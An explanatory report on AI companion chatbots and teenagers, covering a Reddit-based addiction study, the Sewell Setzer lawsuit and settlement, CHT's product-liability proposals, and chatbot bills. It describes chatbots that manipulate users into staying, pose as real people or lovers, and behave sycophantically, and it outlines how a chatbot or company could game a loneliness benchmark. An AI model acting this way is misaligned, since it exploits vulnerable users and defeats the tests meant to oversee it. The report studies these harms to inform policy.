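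### Teenagers who say they can't stop

Teenagers' own accounts are more alarming. Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots* summarises an analysis of 318 Reddit posts about relying too much on Character.AI, all by people who gave their age as 13 to 17. In about a quarter of the posts, the writer appeared to use it for emotional or psychological support. Many described use that began as harmless or helpful and became hard to give up. Some reported lost sleep, trouble at school and strained relationships.

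The researchers compared the posts with six signs of behavioural addiction:

- Conflict: wanting to continue while feeling bad about how much they used it.
- Salience: growing more attached to chatbots in place of people.
- Withdrawal: feeling sad, anxious or incomplete without them.
- Tolerance: needing more and more use to feel satisfied.
- Relapse: stopping, then returning days or weeks later.
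- Mood modification: turning to chatbots for relief from stress or loneliness.

Withdrawal and salience together come close to emotional dependence. The researchers found all six signs across the posts, but not necessarily in any one teenager. No clinician examined the writers, and nobody checked their ages.

The larger limit is how the researchers chose the 318 posts. They looked for teenagers who were complaining of overreliance, so the posts can show what overreliance feels like but not how common it is. Teenagers who used Character.AI for a week and got bored had little reason to write about it, and some who were in serious trouble may never have posted.

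There are good reasons to think adolescents may be more susceptible than adults. Psychologists have long argued that sensitivity to reward and to the approval of others rises early in adolescence, while self-control continues to develop into adulthood. A chatbot that always approves, at any hour, appeals to this sensitivity, and limiting its use takes self-control. Teenagers are also still learning how to keep a friendship going after an argument or a rejection. An adult who turns to an AI companion after a quarrel has usually made up with friends before, but a fourteen-year-old may have had much less practice.

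This argument is plausible, but it is based on what psychologists know about adolescence in general. The trial with OpenAI and the Character.AI surveys can't test it because their participants were adults. A good test would follow teenagers from before they started using companions and record their friendships, mood and sleep as well as their hours of use. It would also need to count those who stopped without difficulty, since trying out a chatbot character can be just brief play.

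### The death of Sewell Setzer

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that the chatbots drew her son into an emotional and sexual relationship and presented themselves as real people, including a therapist and a lover. She also alleged that he withdrew from the rest of his life as a result, and that the company knowingly offered a dangerous product to children.

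Character.AI said it was heartbroken by his death and announced new safety measures, including a message directing users who mentioned harming themselves to a suicide prevention line. It contested the lawsuit. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, without making the terms public.

The case settled before trial, so no court decided whether the conversations caused or contributed to Setzer's death, whether a safer design would have prevented it, or what part other things in his life may have played. Garcia's account remains an allegation, and the settlement doesn't prove it.

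Barcay spoke about the case in May 2025, while it was still before the court and his own organisation was supporting it. He described an "incredibly intense, emotionally dependent, arguably abusive relationship with an AI companion". The word "arguably" is necessary because "abusive" usually describes how one person treats another, and a chatbot can produce manipulative or sexual messages without intending anything. The conversations quoted in the lawsuit are much stronger evidence of what the chatbots wrote to the child than of why he died.

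A single case can show that a danger is real enough to plan for, but not how often it occurs. Lawsuits don't provide a count either, because some families never learn what their child said to a chatbot and others choose not to sue. Some teenagers who used companions and died by suicide would have done so without chatbots. To estimate how much companions add to the risk, researchers would have to compare suicide attempts and deaths between teenagers who use them and similar teenagers who don't, accounting for how unwell each group was beforehand.

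## What do Barcay and the Center for Humane Technology want changed?

Barcay wants companies to design chatbots differently, and the Center for Humane Technology (CHT) wants the law to hold companies responsible when a harmful design injures someone. Barcay has discussed design at length. CHT's legal proposals appear in policy documents that don't carry his name, but they are based on the idea that AI systems are products, which he has also said.

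### Chatbots that follow people's better intentions

In his May 2025 interview for the Center for Humane Technology, Barcay wished for a model that would learn "who you want it to become". He distinguishes what people want on reflection from what they want in the moment, and this model would presumably learn the former, unlike the somewhat similar improvising chatbot he criticises. For example, a user might tell a chatbot to end their chats after twenty minutes, then want to keep talking late one night. A model trained on his reactions would keep talking, while one that followed his instructions would end the chat. Developers could move towards the second kind of model by asking users to rate answers a week later as well as immediately.

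Barcay doubted that "the incentives are pointing there", because a rival that kept talking on Tuesday might win the customer. Pataranutaporn replied that people may be asking too much of technology, and that better products also need regulation and civic education.

Some AI designs do help people think for themselves or meet other people. In an experiment Pataranutaporn described, people were better at spotting faulty reasoning when an AI asked them Socratic questions than when it always gave them the correct answer. Barcay also mentions that the dating app Hinge uses AI to coach people on their profiles, aiming to get them off the app and on to good dates. But Hinge's customers already want to meet someone, unlike many people who open a companion app.

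### Testing whether a model makes people lonelier

Maes wants benchmarks, or standard tests, that measure whether a model helps people socialise or pulls them away from other people. Pataranutaporn would also measure loneliness and emotional dependence, and sees their trial with OpenAI as a starting point.

One such test could compare a company's new model with its old one. Independent researchers would recruit 2,000 users of a companion app, give each person one of the two models at random, and follow them for eight weeks. They would measure loneliness, dependence and time spent with other people at the start and the end. If people with the new model talked to it for longer and saw their friends less than people with the old one, that would count against the new model. With 1,000 people in each group, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one-eighth of a standard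 deviation. With 109 in each group, as in the MIT and OpenAI trial, the difference would have to be about three times as large for the same chance of detection.

A company could game this test in several ways. It could submit a restrained version and change the persona after passing, or recruit people who rarely use the app, so that the average hid any harm to heavy users. If the app itself asked the questions, the chatbot might learn to talk people into cheerful answers. Maes suggested letting models track their own benchmark scores and optimise for them, which could make this worse. Testers could prevent much of this gaming by using the product as ordinary customers, repeating the test after major updates and reporting separately on people who were already heavy users before the test.

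Pataranutaporn hopes developers will eventually be able to simulate a new model's effects on people before releasing it. This would be much cheaper than an eight-week trial, but a simulated user can't become lonely, so someone would still have to check the simulation against real people.

### Should a chatbot talk about its feelings?

Maes proposed that a chatbot should never refer to its own beliefs, intentions, goals or experiences, because it has none. Testers could check this fairly easily by counting such statements in a large sample of conversations. Barcay would even include "that's a really interesting idea", which he called a fake emotion. A strict version of the rule would also remove some useful sentences, such as "I think the last train is at 11:40, but I'm not sure", which gives the user a good reason to check.

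Pataranutaporn was more cautious about the rule, because people enjoy theatre and video games in which characters pretend to have feelings. In one of his experiments, a virtual Elon Musk helped students learn if they liked Musk and hindered them if they didn't. He thinks the danger begins when people can no longer tell fiction from reality.

Turkle shares Maes's premise that chatbots have no inner life. At the April 2025 panel, she proposed three "rules of the road" for designing companions. Barcay called them "all terrific" in his written introduction to the recording, but he didn't list them there, so his endorsement gives designers little guidance.

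A 2026 episode of the Center for Humane Technology's podcast complicates Maes's rule. Barcay and Harris interviewed David Dalrymple, an AI alignment researcher known as Davidad, who believes that advanced models have developed opinions and something like an inner life. He thinks that training a model to deny this teaches it to lie and makes it less trustworthy. Harris said that a model that talks openly about internal states may be more honest, but people may also become more attached to it.

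Davidad admitted that he has no scientific evidence to settle what lies behind the models' behaviour. His objection is also stronger against making a chatbot deny inner states than against having it not mention them. A companion can leave out "I missed you today" without claiming to have no inner states. If a user asks whether it loves her, it can answer that experts disagree about what such systems experience. Maes's rule would work better if it limited unprompted displays of feeling rather than requiring companions to deny having feelings.

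In the same conversation, Barcay took what he called a "relatively hardline stance" that people should treat AI systems as products, not beings, though he is open to the philosophical question in the long run. He was arguing against rights for AI, but the same view supports CHT's case for product liability.

### How product liability would apply to a chatbot

Product liability law holds manufacturers and sellers responsible for injuries caused by defective products. The Center for Humane Technology explained how it would extend this to AI in its 2024 policy paper, *A Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use*. The paper places most of the responsibility on developers, because they can usually prevent harm at the lowest cost. An injured person could win a lawsuit by showing that an unsafe design or inadequate warnings caused the harm.

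A court would judge a design by weighing the likelihood and seriousness of the harm against the cost of a safer design and any loss of usefulness. Suppose a companion app pleads with a 14-year-old to stay whenever she says goodnight, and after months of lost sleep she needs medical treatment. Her lawyers could easily show that a safer design was possible, since the wellness app Flourish produced no manipulative goodbyes in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues. It would be much harder to prove that the app caused her illness, because teenagers lose sleep for many reasons.

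Developers would also have to act on dangers discovered after release, for instance by updating or recalling the product. If a developer had tested its system, reduced the risks and published an "AI Data Sheet", a court would presume that it had taken reasonable care, and the injured person would have to prove otherwise.

The framework fits companion chatbots less well than CHT's campaigning might suggest. It covers only the most capable general models and a list of high-risk uses, such as decisions about jobs, housing and health care. Companionship isn't on the list, so a small companion app running on a less capable model could fall outside the framework. The examples of harm include physical injury and discrimination, but not emotional dependence. The paper's definition of the most capable models also comes from a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

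### What the Garcia ruling decided

CHT has also pursued product liability in court. According to its *Litigation Case Study*, CHT served as expert consultant to Megan Garcia's lawyers in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the case over Sewell Setzer's death. It taught them how the technology worked, researched the design of Character.AI and similar chatbots, and helped shape the public argument.

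On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims. At this stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim, so Conway didn't decide whether Character.AI was defective or caused Setzer's death.

She ruled that the app was a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, such as the failure to confirm users' ages or the characters' human mannerisms, but not where they concerned the ideas expressed in the conversations. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but said she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". She also allowed claims against Google to continue.

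In the Center for Humane Technology's *Statement from the Tech Justice Law Project*, Camille Carlton of CHT called the ruling "a tidal shift" for AI developers. The judge kept the company's founders in the case while Garcia gathered evidence on whether the court had jurisdiction over them, and she let the founders renew their objection later. CHT's case study overstates this decision when it says she "pierced the corporate veil." The case later settled, and other courts don't have to follow a ruling by one district judge.

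In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Eric Goldman rejects the distinction between an app's design and its content, arguing that nobody can discuss the defects of such an app without discussing what it expresses. His objection is strong when the alleged defect is a chatbot's human mannerisms, which consist largely of words, but much weaker when it is a missing age check or a missing button for reporting abuse.

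Goldman also argued that the First Amendment rules out mandatory age checks online. A month later, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires them on pornography sites, so the argument no longer holds for every kind of site. Whether it holds for companion chatbots is unsettled.

Injured users may be able to sue even if courts don't classify chatbots as products. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), writing about liability for AI-based technology, point to a California court that refused to treat social media platforms as products but let negligence claims continue. In March 2026, a jury found Instagram and YouTube negligent in how they designed and ran their platforms.

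### Bills and laws

The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) has backed the AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. CHT's statement, *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable*, praises the senators for introducing the bill but does not quote Barcay. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* explains that the bill would classify AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court over the harm they cause. It would also cancel contract terms that make users give up their rights, but it doesn't specify how companies must build their systems.

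LegisTrack's *AI LEAD Act* listed the bill as in committee in February 2026, and it does not appear to have become law since. On 30 November, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harms to children or guard against them.

Other federal bills deal directly with minors. The GUARD Act, which Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. The CHATBOT Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026, would instead let parents set time limits, adjust privacy settings and turn off rewards and notifications.

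States have moved faster. New York's companion law, which took effect in November 2025, requires companies to detect signs of suicidal thinking and refer users to crisis services. Companies must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start and every three hours during a long conversation. California's law, SB 243, followed in January 2026 with similar rules on suicide. It also requires companies to remind users they know to be minors, every three hours, to take a break, and to take steps to keep sexually explicit material from them. People injured by a violation of the California law can sue.

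These laws address suicide risk and confusion about what the user is talking to, but they do much less about dependence. Someone who talks to a companion for forty minutes every night will never reach the three-hour reminder, and most adults with an AI partner already know it is software. Neither law requires a company to find out whether its product makes people lonelier.

Some newer bills come closer to Barcay's concerns. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. Michigan's SB 760, which has passed one chamber, has provisions on humanised or emotional systems and on designing for engagement. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to shape these laws with rules that would exempt some of their key products. An exemption for general assistants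 could cover ChatGPT.

### Bans, age checks and parental controls

Character.AI restricted its product before any federal law required it to. It capped minors' open-ended chats at two hours a day, then ended them by 25 November 2025. Karandeep Anand, then its chief executive, discussed the company's approach at Synapse in February 2026, the day after Barcay's talk there. According to Synapse's *It takes just a few tech leaders to put their foot down* (2026), he described his "red lines", debated where effective guardrails become moral policing, and placed responsibility on the platforms. CHT agrees with him about the platforms' responsibility.

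The ban had a downside for young users. Bryant (2025), in *More than a Chatbot*, writes that members of a youth advisory council expected it to bring grief, confusion and anger. She adds that many young people used the site to write stories and had kept healthy boundaries. If these attachments are strong enough to be dangerous, ending them suddenly will probably hurt too. That is a good reason to wind a service down slowly and direct users to other support, but it does little to justify offering the service to new children.

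The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank whose donors include technology companies, makes the most detailed case against bans. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) opposes bans for minors and age checks for all users, and warns lawmakers not to "scapegoat sycophancy". She prefers transparency, parental controls and targeted safeguards, including rules for conversations in which a child mentions suicide.

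Ambrose proposes a "child flag" as an alternative to age checks. A parent would mark a device as a child's during setup, and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the mark and block that content. Adults wouldn't have to show identification. This matters for products people tell their secrets to, because a company that held both a user's passport and their private conversations would attract thieves. But the flag works only if a parent sets it, and a teenager who has hidden a companion app may also have an old phone without the flag.

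Ambrose's advice on sycophancy is less convincing, because parental controls wouldn't have corrected the training behind OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025, and they don't protect adults.

### A duty to test first

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to impose a duty of care. Companies would have to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to minors, test their chatbots for such harm and publish the results. The group argues that companies can quietly drop voluntary commitments, and that teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards. It cites Common Sense Media, which in October 2026 rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" because it didn't reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional.

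Character.AI's bankruptcy strengthens the case for acting before harm occurs. The company filed on 12 October 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that cites high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" as causes. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company says it will wind down the platform if it receives no suitable bid. The threat of lawsuits can discourage careless design, but a family that sues a bankrupt company may recover little. The technology may also outlast the company. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that Disney has opened the bidding for a licence at $20 million.

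CHT's framework already includes a duty of reasonable care, so the two proposals are compatible. Both would need to specify what a company must test for. Testers can already check whether a chatbot refers a suicidal teenager to a hotline, and regulators could require this check now. No equally quick test exists for dependence, which may take months to develop and looks different from one user to the next.
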